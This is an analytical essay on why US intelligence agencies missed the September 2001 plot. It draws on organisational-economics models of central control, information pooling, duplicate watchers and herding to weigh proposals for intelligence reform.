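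The memo contained no direct warning of the plot, but its main suspect was an associate of Hani Hanjour, one of the hijackers. Williams had opened an investigation of the suspect, but the FBI closed it because the suspect was abroad. When the suspect returned, border officials had no procedure for telling Williams.

On 15 August a flight school employee called the FBI in Minneapolis about Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who had no pilot's licence but had paid more than $6,000 in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. Agents interviewed him and concluded that he and others were probably planning to seize an aircraft. They arrested him, then spent almost four weeks trying to get an intelligence warrant to search his belongings. They failed because officials in both Minneapolis and headquarters misunderstood what the law required. After the attacks, investigators found substantial evidence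 in his belongings connecting him to Ramzi Binalshibh, one of the plot's main planners.

The agents in Minneapolis did not know about Williams's memo, which could have helped them get the warrant. Another FBI office was holding a terrorist who could have identified Moussaoui as a member of al-Qaeda, but nobody asked him. Zegart also counts the arrest as a mistake, because surveillance might have revealed more. That seems harsh, since the arresting agent wanted to "freeze the situation", and investigators would have blamed him if he had let Moussaoui go and then lost him.

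The CIA's leadership heard about the case before the FBI's did. In late August the DCI, George Tenet, received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he took no action because he regarded the case as an FBI matter. The FBI's assistant director for counterterrorism heard about it weeks after Tenet, and its acting director did not hear until 11 September. By the end of August FBI headquarters had received the Phoenix memo, the Minneapolis request and the news that Mihdhar and Hazmi were probably in the country, but nobody there considered them together.

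### The August briefing

These leads arrived during a period of general alarm. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, officials at the start of 2001 were receiving frequent but fragmentary reports of threats almost everywhere the United States had interests. By summer the reports suggested that al-Qaeda would soon kill many Americans, probably overseas. Embassies received warnings and the military cancelled exercises.

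At home the government did much less. On 2 July the FBI told police forces and other agencies that it could not rule out an attack inside the United States. On 19 July its acting director discussed the threat with the heads of all 56 field offices, but asked them only to have teams ready to collect evidence after an attack. He did not ask them to question informants or search their files for a plot. *The System Was Blinking Red* concludes that the domestic agencies "never mobilized in response to the threat".

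President George W. Bush had asked about the possibility of an attack at home. The CIA answered on 6 August with an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US" in the President's Daily Brief, its most secret current intelligence report. About 82 per cent of the text concerned events between 1993 and 1999, by Zegart's count, though critics later treated the item as proof that Bush had ignored a warning. It also mentioned recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York, but the people involved turned out to be Yemeni tourists taking photographs.

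The CIA also told Bush that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden, and he remembered finding this heartening. The FBI had inflated the figure by counting individual suspects separately and including every case about terrorist funding, and the CIA had simply repeated it. The brief left out Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's journey to Los Angeles, although the CIA had both in its own files. It also left out the Phoenix memo, which the FBI had never sent to the CIA. The CIA had therefore failed both to use its own information and to obtain the FBI's, and the brief gave the president little reason to ask for more.

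### A declaration of war that few people received

Tenet's 1998 "declaration of war" memo shows that a leader can state a priority without changing much. He sent it on 4 December only to several CIA officials and his deputy for managing the wider intelligence community. The deputy removed the passages on covert action and faxed the rest to the heads of the main agencies. The head of the NSA thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials believed they were already doing all they could, so they thought it was meant for the other agencies.

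In *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform*, Senator Shelby attributes the agencies' slow response to the fragmented authority of the Director of Central Intelligence, and recommends giving him more power over budgets and management. This explanation fits the NSA's reaction to Tenet's memo, but many senior CIA officials never heard of the memo, and Tenet already had the power to reach them.

Tenet tried to shift resources to al-Qaeda but had limited success, even within the CIA. On 11 September 2001 only five analysts were working on bin Laden. In late 2000 he had recognised that the Counterterrorist Center, the CIA unit meant to combine the collection and analysis of intelligence on terrorism, was weak at studying long-term threats. The agency agreed to add about ten analysts, which officials regarded as a major bureaucratic victory, but the centre struggled to find them. Senior analysts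 avoided the posts because they gained more from writing short daily reports. The head of the new branch started work on 10 September 2001. The centre's budget had, however, survived when other parts of the CIA suffered cuts, and Tenet told the Commission that rebuilding the whole agency was his strategy against terrorism. After the attacks, the CIA moved more than 400 people to the centre.

According to the Hoover essay, which draws on the congressional inquiry, the centre's director also turned down an offer from the Defense Intelligence Agency to help track al-Qaeda, because he feared for the safety of sources. The analysts who offered had essentially the same security clearances as the CIA's. He rejected a similar offer from the FAA, which had most of the government's expertise on airline security.

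The refusal of the FAA's offer may have mattered more than it appeared to. In August 1999 FAA analysts had considered a "suicide hijacking operation", but thought it unlikely because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. People who knew al-Qaeda well might have questioned the assumption that hijackers would want to bargain. The CIA wrote no assessments of how terrorists might use hijacked aircraft. Neither agency knew both al-Qaeda and aviation well, though nobody can say that closer cooperation would have produced the right answer.

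The Hoover essay calls the closed channels that produced this behaviour "stovepipes". Information rose from a target through its collectors and specialist analysts to a few readers, and little passed between channels. The channels were an unplanned result of Cold War compartmentation, and they existed inside agencies as well as between them. When the CIA created the Counterterrorist Center in 1986 to bring spies and analysts together, officers from the spying side asked for extra safes to keep their papers from the analysts beside them, who had the same clearances.

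### Twenty-three missed opportunities

By Zegart's count, the CIA missed 11 opportunities to uncover or disrupt the plot and the FBI missed 12. The table groups the main ones by cause, although some had more than one cause.

| Main cause | Missed opportunity | Where the obstacle lay |
|---|---|---|
| Not collected | January 2000: nobody resumes the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi after Bangkok | Inside the CIA |
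| Not collected | July 2001: FBI leaders do not ask field offices to look for a plot | Inside the FBI |
| Not shared | January 2000 to January 2001: the CIA fails three times to watchlist the men or alert the FBI | Between agencies |
| Not shared | May and June 2001: CIA staff do not tell FBI colleagues about the visa | Between agencies |
| Not given priority | June 2001: a report that a senior al-Qaeda figure is sending people to the United States goes to an office that only wants to find and arrest him | Inside the CIA |
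| Not given priority | July 2001: headquarters does not act on the Phoenix memo | Inside the FBI |
| Not given priority | August 2001: the FBI labels the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi "routine" | Inside the FBI |
| No authority to act, as officials believed | August 2001: FBI officials think they cannot open a criminal search for Mihdhar | Inside the FBI |
| No authority to act, as officials believed | August 2001: Minneapolis agents cannot get a warrant for Moussaoui's belongings | Inside the FBI |

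The total of 23 overstates the number of separate opportunities, because they fall into six strands. Ten concern Mihdhar and Hazmi, four the Moussaoui case, four the FBI's weak response to general warnings, and three the Phoenix memo. The other two are the June report and the August briefing, which are separate strands. If the agencies had a one-in-ten probability of taking each opportunity, they would miss all of them about 9 per cent of the time with 23 independent chances and about 53 per cent of the time with six.

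Zegart also argues that a failure rate of 100 per cent suggests something fundamentally broken. But the rate is 100 per cent for every successful attack, because the attack would have been prevented if the authorities had successfully used any chance to stop it. To estimate how often the agencies normally failed, she would have to include plots that they stopped. Her individual cases are better evidence than her total, since they show the same habits of withholding information and waiting for someone else to act.

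### What a stronger chief could have changed

Seven of the CIA's 11 misses were failures to tell another agency something. Tenet already commanded the people who kept the information back, so to prevent such failures he needed better procedures inside the CIA more than new powers outside it. He could have ordered the CIA to report every known al-Qaeda member to the State Department, and he later admitted that it should have watchlisted Mihdhar immediately.

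New powers might have helped Tenet change people's habits. He had tried to make service in another agency a condition of promotion, but the agencies ignored him because they did not want to lend their best staff. A chief who controlled careers across the intelligence community could have enforced the rule. Even then, officials posted to another agency might still not have shared what they knew. In May 2001, the CIA official who kept his suspicions to himself was working inside the FBI.

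Giving the DCI control of the budget could have mattered over several years. Tenet could not see how other agencies spent their money, and his staff struggled to draw up a combined budget for counterterrorism. A DCI with that control might have moved funds from satellites to human sources. But the congressional inquiry considered it exceptionally difficult to place a source inside al-Qaeda, so extra money might not have produced one before 2001.

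The strongest argument for a more powerful intelligence chief comes from late August 2001. Tenet knew about Moussaoui, and the CIA had just helped to watchlist two al-Qaeda members who were probably in the country. If he had also been responsible for the FBI's intelligence work, he could not have dismissed Moussaoui as another agency's case. He could have demanded a nationwide search and asked whether the leads were connected. However, he would have had only about two weeks. He would also still have had to notice these reports among all the others, and the news did not reach the FBI's own chief, who was already powerful.

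Most of the FBI's 12 misses happened within the bureau itself. It had formally made terrorism its top priority in 1998, but only 6 per cent of its staff were working on it when the attacks came. A new chief above the FBI would have inherited the same autonomous field offices and weak computers. He might have put more pressure on the bureau's director to change them, but he could not have changed them by issuing another statement of priorities.

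The same agencies had cooperated much better a short time earlier. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings, and a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. For several weeks the FBI shared information widely, and warnings reached airport managers and local police. The Commission attributes this partly to fears about computer failures at the new year, and at least as much to public knowledge of Ressam's arrest. Nobody had reorganised the agencies, and the 1995 procedures were already in force. Publicity and alarm led the agencies to cooperate, which Tenet's memo had failed to do, but the effort faded within weeks. In the summer of 2001, by contrast, most of the warnings were secret.

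### Four explanations

The 9/11 Commission blames failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Only its criticism of management directly supports stronger central authority. The Commission compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to coordinate them. The failure to keep track of Mihdhar and Hazmi in Bangkok fits this description well.

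The 9/11 Commission's criticism of imagination concerns analysis rather than authority. Since Pearl Harbor, US agencies had developed a method for anticipating surprise attacks. Analysts would imagine how an enemy might strike, list the signs, look for them, and prepare defences. The Counterterrorist Center did not apply this method to hijacked aircraft. If it had, the Commission believes, analysts would soon have realised that the attackers needed someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have become one of the signs to look for, and both the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would have matched it. This judgement relies on some hindsight, because analysts would also have had lists of signs for many attacks that never came. Still, the exercise would have taken little effort, and Tenet could have ordered it himself.

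The other two failures involved people above or outside the intelligence agencies. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001, and officials regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable. The Commission found that presidents had few military options short of invasion, and that the agencies were still relying on institutions built for the Cold War. A more powerful DCI could have argued for a tougher policy but would not have had the authority to adopt one.

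Zegart treats many of these problems as a single failure to adapt after the Soviet Union collapsed. Experts had warned about it repeatedly between 1991 and 2001, when twelve major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for changing the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out only 35. The CIA could have adopted 23 of the recommendations on its own, but it did nothing about 21 of them. This is her best evidence that outside interference and weak central authority do not fully explain the failure. It does not show which recommendations would have stopped the plot, or whether all of them were sensible.

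Lerner thinks the agencies performed quite well and fell short mainly because of legal barriers, "real or imagined", which Congress removed within weeks of the attacks. He would have made those legal changes and left most of the agencies' structure unchanged. The search for Mihdhar supports his view, and misunderstandings of the law also delayed the Moussaoui warrant. But legal barriers do not explain the lost trail in Bangkok, the missing watchlist entries or the neglect of the Phoenix memo, which fit Zegart's account better.

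Lerner and Zegart also disagree about why FBI agents withheld information. Lerner's explanation is mainly that judges and lawyers had taught them to, and Zegart's is mainly that their work and promotions depended on winning cases in court. Changing the rules should gradually change agents' behaviour if Lerner is right, but much of their caution would outlast the rules if Zegart is. Lamberth's treatment of one agent supports Lerner, while the similar secrecy at the CIA, where the wall had much less influence, supports Zegart.

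The Hoover Institution essay argues that the main problem was a lack of agility. An agile intelligence organisation can move people quickly, draw on outside experts, pass information to everyone working on a problem, and deliver results in time. This is close to Zegart's diagnosis, but the essay is more doubtful about the value of reorganisation. It recommends ordinary management tools, including common security clearances, a record of who is working on what, and an alert system that tells staff when to take more risks. It also recommends checking whether people have carried out an order, which could have shown Tenet early in 1999 how little his memo had changed.

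## Local knowledge against joint action

In the summer of 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix and a flight school employee in Minnesota were among the people who noticed something odd. They knew more about their suspects than headquarters did, but they could not see what people elsewhere had found. Economists have argued since the 1930s, at first about socialist planning, over how to use such local knowledge without losing the benefits of acting together.

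### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority should plan an economy or many people should each plan part of it. He thought the answer depended on which system would make fuller use of what people already know. He conceded that a body of experts might be the best judge of scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, can earn a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty.

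Such knowledge is hard to send to a central authority. Officials compiling statistics group together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and those details may determine what someone should do. Hayek concluded that planners must find a way to leave these decisions to the "man on the spot", especially when circumstances change quickly. The staff of Moussaoui's flight school noticed that he was unusual, which a national count of foreign flight students would not have shown.

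But Hayek acknowledged that the man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the world. In a market, he learns this from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why. Intelligence agencies have no equivalent. The CIA's knowledge of Mihdhar's visa made anything the FBI's informant in San Diego could say about him more valuable, but the FBI there had no price from which to learn this. Hayek's case for decentralisation is therefore weaker for intelligence than for trade.

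Hayek was arguing partly against the socialist economist Oskar Lange, who believed that a planner could reproduce the results of a market and take better account of effects that buyers and sellers ignore. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) compares these effects to the gains a company makes when its parts work together. Car makers can save a great deal by building several models on shared components, but only if several divisions adopt them. A manager who chooses the parts that best suit her own cars may raise costs for the whole company.

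### A model of the trade-off

Garicano and Rayo describe a boss and two agents, such as the managers of two restaurants. The agents can adopt a common menu, a joint task worth V in total, or each can tailor a menu to local customers, separate tasks worth v1 and v2. If only one agent chooses the joint task, that agent produces nothing, while the other still produces the value of its own separate task.

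Everyone knows V. The values v1 and v2 are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both agents know both values, but the boss knows neither. Ideally, the agents would work together whenever V is at least v1 + v2.

A boss who takes control cannot tell when the separate tasks are worth more, so he orders the joint task every time and gets V.

If the agents decide for themselves, they split the proceeds of the joint task equally. An agent will join only if V/2 is at least as much as the separate task would bring, so the joint task goes ahead only when v1 and v2 are both at or below V/2. The average output follows in four steps:

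1. If the agents always worked separately, they would produce 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 on average.
2. The chance that one value is at or below V/2 is V/2, so the chance that both are is V²/4.
3. When both are, each value averages V/4, and the separate tasks would have produced V/2 in total. The joint task produces V, which is a gain of V/2.
4. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives V³/8, so average output is 1 + V³/8.

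Central control is better when V > 1 + V³/8, or equivalently when V³ − 8V + 8 < 0, which factors into (V − 2)(V² + 2V − 4) < 0. Garicano and Rayo assume that V is below 2, because otherwise the joint task would always be best. The first bracket is then negative, so the second must be positive, which requires V to exceed √5 − 1, or about 1.24. The separate tasks are worth 1 on average, so the joint task must be worth about 24 per cent more before an ignorant boss should take over.

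Someone with perfect knowledge would choose the larger of V and v1 + v2. For V between 1 and 2, this produces V + (2 − V)³/6 on average.

| Value of the joint task | Boss decides | Agents decide | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.52 |

The boss errs by coordinating too much. If V is 1.1 and the separate tasks are worth 0.8 and 0.7, he orders the joint task and gets 1.1 instead of 1.5, a loss of 0.4. He makes this mistake about 40 per cent of the time when V is 1.1, but only 12.5 per cent of the time when V is 1.5.

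The agents coordinate too little. If V is 1.1 and the separate tasks are worth 0.7 and 0.2, they should work together, since 1.1 is more than the combined 0.9. But the first agent refuses because it would receive only 0.55 from the joint task, less than the 0.7 from its own. Agents make this mistake about 30 per cent of the time in both cases, but the average loss from it rises from 0.19 to 0.32 as V increases.

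### The FBI's field offices

Garicano and Rayo use the FBI as an example. Its 56 field offices were quite separate, and the head of each could generally set its priorities and assign its staff. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves*, the bureau generally judged performance by the number of arrests, indictments, prosecutions and convictions.

This arrangement suited ordinary crime, because local knowledge solves cases and convictions are easy to count. It could also work well after a terrorist attack. When a truck bomb exploded under the World Trade Center in February 1993, the FBI traced a fragment of the truck to a rental company. Within a week, agents arrested the renter when he came back for his $400 deposit.

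Preventing the next attack was a different job, because much of its value came from connecting cases. A file on flight students in Phoenix was more useful when read with a file on Moussaoui in Minneapolis. In the model's terms, V had risen, but the FBI still rewarded agents for v1 and v2. Terrorism investigations could run for years without an arrest, and agents did not expect them to help their careers. In 2000, twice as many agents worked on drugs as on counterterrorism.

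The FBI's way of allocating credit made matters worse. It put a single "office of origin" in charge of each investigation, and New York held all the bin Laden cases. Other offices were often reluctant to work on cases that they did not control and got no credit for. The agents in the model, by contrast, split the proceeds equally. If one agent took everything, the other would never join, and if one took 90 per cent, average output at V = 1.1 would fall from 1.17 to 1.06, less than the boss achieves.

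Legal concerns also discouraged agents from sharing information, even with colleagues. The 9/11 Commission's *Law Enforcement, Counterterrorism, and Intelligence Collection in the United States* explains that defence lawyers might be able to obtain anything agents put in a case file. Managers likewise discouraged analysts from writing assessments that could weaken a prosecution.

Louis Freeh, the FBI's director from 1993 to June 2001, could have intervened. He regarded terrorism as a major threat and urged agents to prevent attacks. But he also believed that the field offices should do most of the work, so he cut headquarters staff and did not impose his views on the offices. He later said it was hard to tell their managers to do more counterterrorism without giving them more resources.

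Dale Watson, who headed the FBI's new Counterterrorism Division, presented a national strategy to the heads of all the field offices in 2000. They told him that they lacked the analysts, linguists and technical experts to carry it out. He considered handing much of the bureau's drug work to another agency to free up staff, but most FBI managers opposed such a large change. They were partly protecting their own territory, but the drug cases they would have given up also had real value.

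Nobody has measured V for the FBI, so the model cannot show that the bureau's offices were above the threshold. Garicano and Rayo treat their cases as parables rather than direct evidence of cause and effect. The example does show how an organisation can suit one task and then fail at another, even if nobody performs the old task badly.

### Catching criminals and preventing attacks

*Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) applies organisational economics to the failure to prevent the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had kept weapons of mass destruction. Richard Posner, a federal judge, also argued at length that the FBI's two jobs conflicted.

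A criminal investigator needs evidence that a court will accept, and sharing it is risky because a leak may warn a suspect or help the defence. An intelligence officer collects fragments that may never amount to proof. He may prefer to watch a suspect or recruit him as an informant, because an arrest warns the rest of the group. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Posner criticises the FBI for arresting six men from Lackawanna, New York, in 2002 who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. He suggests that an intelligence agency might have tried to recruit one of them.

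The difference in how managers measure success in criminal and intelligence work may matter more. They can count arrests and convictions, but the earlier an agency disrupts a plot, the harder it is to know whether the plot would have succeeded. Posner argues that able people prefer jobs with objective measures of performance, so the best recruits in a combined agency will move towards criminal work. Training them in intelligence will not help much if they keep trying to return to the main career path. He also thinks one organisation needs fairly uniform rules for pay, promotion and recruitment, so its dominant task will shape the rules for its other work.

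This argument goes beyond Garicano and Rayo's model. A stronger FBI director might order agents to cooperate, but he would still have to decide what work earns promotion. Rewarding patience and information sharing might weaken the criminal investigations that the bureau did well.

Posner, in *Remaking Domestic Intelligence*, therefore proposes a separate domestic intelligence agency with perhaps 1,500 employees and no responsibility for prosecutions. The government would have one more agency, but each agency would have a more coherent job. He notes that Britain, Canada, France and Israel, among others, separate domestic intelligence from the national police. That is a reason to take the idea seriously, but the good reputations of those countries' agencies don't measure how well they prevent attacks. Posner also accepts that what suits those countries may not suit the United States.

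His proposal would also create another boundary for information to cross. The FBI would keep a large role in domestic intelligence, so two domestic agencies might follow the same suspects, much as the CIA and FBI already did, one abroad and the other at home. The FBI's success against the 1993 landmarks plot also showed that intelligence and police work are not always incompatible.

By 2005 the FBI had hired hundreds of analysts and agents from outside its traditional fields and created groups in its field offices to supervise intelligence work. In *Intelligence at Home*, a chapter of the official report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, an official from another law-enforcement agency praised the FBI's progress in extracting intelligence from its cases. Posner thought the bureau's efforts had fallen far short. His argument implies that criminal work will keep regaining priority,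 so early praise for new staff and training cannot refute it.

### Changing the assumptions

In the model, the boss knows nothing about the separate tasks. If he sometimes learned both their values, and ordered the joint task the rest of the time, he would match the agents at V = 1.1 only by learning the values about 55 per cent of the time. At V = 1.5 he does better than the agents even if he never learns them.

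A weak central body can bring some of the drawbacks of central control without the benefits, because even a boss who intervenes only when he knows enough can change how the agents work. After Daimler merged with Chrysler in 1998, executives intervened too little at Chrysler to secure the savings from shared components, yet its managers still lost their drive under German owners. Chrysler had been worth about $36 billion before the merger, and its owners later disposed of it for essentially nothing.

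The boss could also ask the agents what their separate tasks are worth, but they have a reason to exaggerate. If the boss orders the joint task whenever the reported values total less than 1.1, the agent whose task is worth 0.7 and whose colleague's is worth 0.2 can avoid it by claiming 0.95. Garicano and Rayo expect exaggeration from both sides in practice, because a manager rewarded for joint results will overstate V. For example, a field office can say it cannot spare anyone from its drug cases, and headquarters can say every threat is urgent.

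The value of the joint task may also change. Suppose V is 0.6 half the time and 1.6 the other half, again averaging 1.1. A boss who always orders the joint task still gets 1.10. Agents who can see the current value get 1.27, because they work together mainly when V is high. A boss who sees V and takes control only when it is 1.6 gets 1.31. This favours temporary central powers over permanent ones, provided someone notices the change and the boss gives up control afterwards.

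If V rises to 1.6 but the agents still think it is 0.6, they produce only 1.12. Telling them the truth would raise this to 1.51, close to the 1.60 that a boss could get by giving orders. The FBI's brief cooperation after Ressam's arrest fits this pattern, since publicity had shown its agents what was at stake.

Adding agents strengthens the case for command if each one is essential. If a joint task is worth 0.75 per person, two agents will both join voluntarily about 56 per cent of the time, while ten will all join less than 6 per cent of the time. Closing every airport would resemble this. But connecting the leads of 2001 did not require all 56 field offices, and an FBI agent could send a colleague a memo without abandoning his own case. For much intelligence work, the model's estimate of what people must give up to cooperate is therefore too high.

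### Pooling information without central command

The result of 1 + V³/8 assumes that the agents have pooled their information, so each knows the value of the other's task. Suppose instead that each knows only the value of his own task and cannot share it.

Suppose V is 1.5. If an agent were certain that the other would join, joining would be worth 0.75 to him, so he would join only if his separate task were worth no more than that. But the other agent reasons in the same way and joins only 75 per cent of the time, which lowers the value of joining to about 0.56 and makes both more reluctant. The reasoning continues until neither joins, except when a separate task is worth nothing, which almost never happens. Average output falls to 1.00 for any V below 2.

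Pooling raises output from 1.00 to 1.17 when V is 1.1, and to 1.42 when V is 1.5, without giving the boss any new power. In the first case, a reformer who compared only isolated agencies (1.00) with a central command (1.10) would choose the command, even though pooling would do better. In the second case, central command is best at 1.50, but pooling achieves more than four-fifths of the improvement.

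In the model, the agents have no reason to lie to each other, because each wants the other to join only when he intends to join too. Real agencies may have reasons to withhold information, such as protecting a source, a prosecution or their share of the credit. Sharing information does not guarantee trust either, since an agent who expects the other to stay away will stay away too, even if both know they would gain from the joint task. If they cooperate only when both separate tasks are worth less than 0.25, output at V = 1.1 is 1.05, and the boss again does better.

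Changing the rewards could help more than changing who is in charge. If each agent received half of everything the two produced, both would want the joint task exactly when it was worth more than the separate ones. If they also pooled their information, they would match the results of perfect knowledge, 1.22 and 1.52. But people who receive only half the reward for their own work may put less effort into it. Some organisations use a milder version. When deciding on promotions, the consulting firm McKinsey considers whether its staff share knowledge with offices in other countries. The FBI could have given agents credit for helping with another office's case.

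Even a well-designed database holds only what someone has thought to record. It could have shown the Minneapolis agents the Phoenix memo, but someone at the flight school still had to decide that Moussaoui was suspicious enough to report.

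## Duplicate watchers and the errors they share

The US government depended on one person's judgement at Moussaoui's flight school. A government can avoid this by asking someone else to look as well, so that one may catch what the other misses. Reformers often treat such duplication as waste, and merging agencies usually removes some of it.

### Landau's case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He describes a pilot who landed safely with a faulty rudder because other features of the aircraft let him compensate. Landau calls an airliner "a very redundant system" and thinks this is why it is reliable. Many experts on public administration instead wanted an organisation in which every unit did its own work perfectly and fitted exactly with the others.

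Such an organisation depends on every part. If a process has 100 steps and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole process works only 36.6 per cent of the time, according to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on Landau's argument. Landau relied on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that engineers can make a system as reliable as they like from unreliable parts by adding enough duplicates. If one part fails 10 per cent of the time, two fail together 1 per cent of the time and three 0.1 per cent. Each duplicate costs about the same as the last but divides the failure rate by ten.

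Duplication also exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau as writing that nobody could detect error in an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts". The blog's example is the US Defense Department, which paid more than $400 million on average for a rocket launch and learned only after SpaceX built a rival rocket that one could cost under $100 million. Similarly, if an intelligence agency without a rival wrongly reports that war is unlikely, ministers have no second assessment that might expose the mistake.

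A strong central authority can also choose duplication. The blog blames the budgeting system of Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, for removing duplication, but a reader replied that McNamara's planners also paid for three separate nuclear forces.

### Three watchers and three rules

People who watch for attacks can raise false alarms as well as miss attacks, whereas Landau's spare parts can fail only by not working. Every extra watcher adds some false alarms. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled both kinds of error in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) and developed the comparison in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their model, fallible people choose between good and bad projects. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one person approves it. In a hierarchy, everyone must approve. A polyarchy therefore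 accepts more bad projects, while a hierarchy rejects more good ones. A committee can fall anywhere in between, depending on how many votes it requires.

Raising an alarm is like approving a project. Suppose that three watchers each miss 30 per cent of threats and raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of quiet days, and that their errors are independent. If p is the chance that one watcher raises an alarm, the chance that at least k out of n do so is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

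C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j watchers from n. Setting p at 0.7 for threats and 0.05 for quiet days gives these results:

| Rule for warning | Threats missed | False alarms on quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| One watcher alone | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 65.7% | About 0.01% |

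If one alarm is enough, the government misses a threat only when all three watchers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of the time. But any one watcher can then cause a false alarm, so false alarms nearly triple. If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the government misses two-thirds of threats. The majority rule produces fewer missed threats and fewer false alarms than a lone watcher.

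Sah and Stiglitz choose between rules by asking what to do when the judges disagree. Acting on a split decision makes sense if the expected benefit from the real cases outweighs the expected cost of the false ones. Suppose a threat arises on one day in 1,000. Exactly one of the three watchers raises an alarm on 18.9 per cent of threat days and 13.5 per cent of quiet days, so a lone alarm is weak evidence. Acting on it is worthwhile only if the harm prevented is more than about 716 times the cost of the precaution. Exactly two watchers raise an alarm on 44.1 per cent of threat days but only 0.7 per cent of quiet days, so the harm prevented need only be more than about 16 times the cost.

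A government can therefore use different rules for different responses. It could send an extra patrol after one alarm and close the airports only after two. It could also change the rules as the danger changes. If the chance of attack rose to one day in 20, one alarm would justify a precaution if the harm prevented were more than about 14 times its cost.

More watchers can reduce both errors further. With six watchers in three pairs, and a warning whenever both members of any pair see a threat, the government would miss 13.3 per cent of threats and raise false alarms on only 0.7 per cent of quiet days. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind would produce perfect decisions, and that only the cost prevents it. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), mentions working hours and delay among the drawbacks of committees. Delay is especially serious for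 warning, because an agreed alarm may arrive after the attack.

The results also depend on how an organisation groups its watchers. Zegart, in *Implementing Change*, a chapter on improving intelligence analysis, reproduces an example by the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond in which nine analysts each watch one type of terrorist group in one region:

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
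|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda affiliates | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet |
| Iranian affiliates | Alarm | Quiet | Alarm |
| Unaffiliated groups | Alarm | Quiet | Quiet |

A bureau chief reports concern if at least two of his three analysts do, and the director warns the president if at least two of the three chiefs report concern. If each bureau covers a region, only the chief for Region A reports concern, so the director gives no warning. If each bureau covers a type of group, the chiefs for al-Qaeda and Iranian affiliates both report concern and the director warns the president, even though the analysts have seen the same things in both cases. A director who read all nine analysts' reports could avoid this problem, which is a reason to pool the evidence as well as the verdicts.

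### When the watchers are blind together

The miss rate of 2.7 per cent depends on the watchers making their mistakes independently. Suppose all three miss the same 20 per cent of threats, perhaps because they trust the same informant or hold the same belief about the enemy. If each misses 30 per cent overall, each must miss 12.5 per cent of the remaining threats, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If those other misses are independent and one alarm is enough, the government misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 per cent.

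So the same three watchers, with the same individual records, can together miss 2.7 per cent of threats or 20 per cent, depending on how often they miss the same ones. An auditor could not detect this difference from each watcher's success rate and would have to check whether they missed the same threats.

Extra watchers soon become almost useless in these conditions. A second reduces misses from 30 to 21.3 per cent, a third reduces them to 20.2 per cent, and even a hundredth could not bring them below 20. Replacing one of the three with someone who misses half of all threats but does not share the blind spot would cut total misses to 10.6 per cent, even though the new watcher is much worse than the old one.

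Watchers can come to share errors by listening to one another. Suppose 25 analysts each have private evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and that war and peace are equally likely beforehand. If they write down their judgements separately, the majority will be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. If they speak in turn and the first two both say there will be no war, the third should agree even if his own evidence points to war, because he can infer two pieces of evidence against his one. Everyone after him faces the same choice, so they all agree and add no information. Economists call this herding. If the first two speakers disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third is in the position of the first. The group will end up wrong about 15.5 per cent of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.58), because a pair of speakers is right together with probability 0.49 and wrong together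 with probability 0.09.

Career worries give analysts another reason to agree, besides trying to be right. In *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, the economist Michael McKee (2008) argues that officials lose more from a bad outcome than they gain from a good one, so they avoid challenging accepted views. An analyst who is wrong along with everyone else is less likely to get a bad review than one who is wrong alone.

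Agreement can mislead even if no analyst makes a mistake or conforms. Zegart gives another of Bendor and Hammond's examples. One bureau finds that 10 of 50 al-Qaeda affiliates are planning attacks, but none of 10 Iranian affiliates. A second bureau finds that 10 of 10 al-Qaeda affiliates and 40 of 50 Iranian affiliates are. Both tell the director that al-Qaeda affiliates are more likely to attack than Iranian ones. But in the combined files, 20 of 60 al-Qaeda affiliates and 40 of 60 Iranian affiliates are planning attacks. The director would need to find out why the bureaus' figures differ so much, but if she saw only their unanimous conclusion, she would have no reason to ask.

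### Sagan's objections

After September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He identified three dangers: a common cause can disable the duplicates or turn one against the rest, people may work less hard when they expect others to do the job, and people who feel safer may take more risks.

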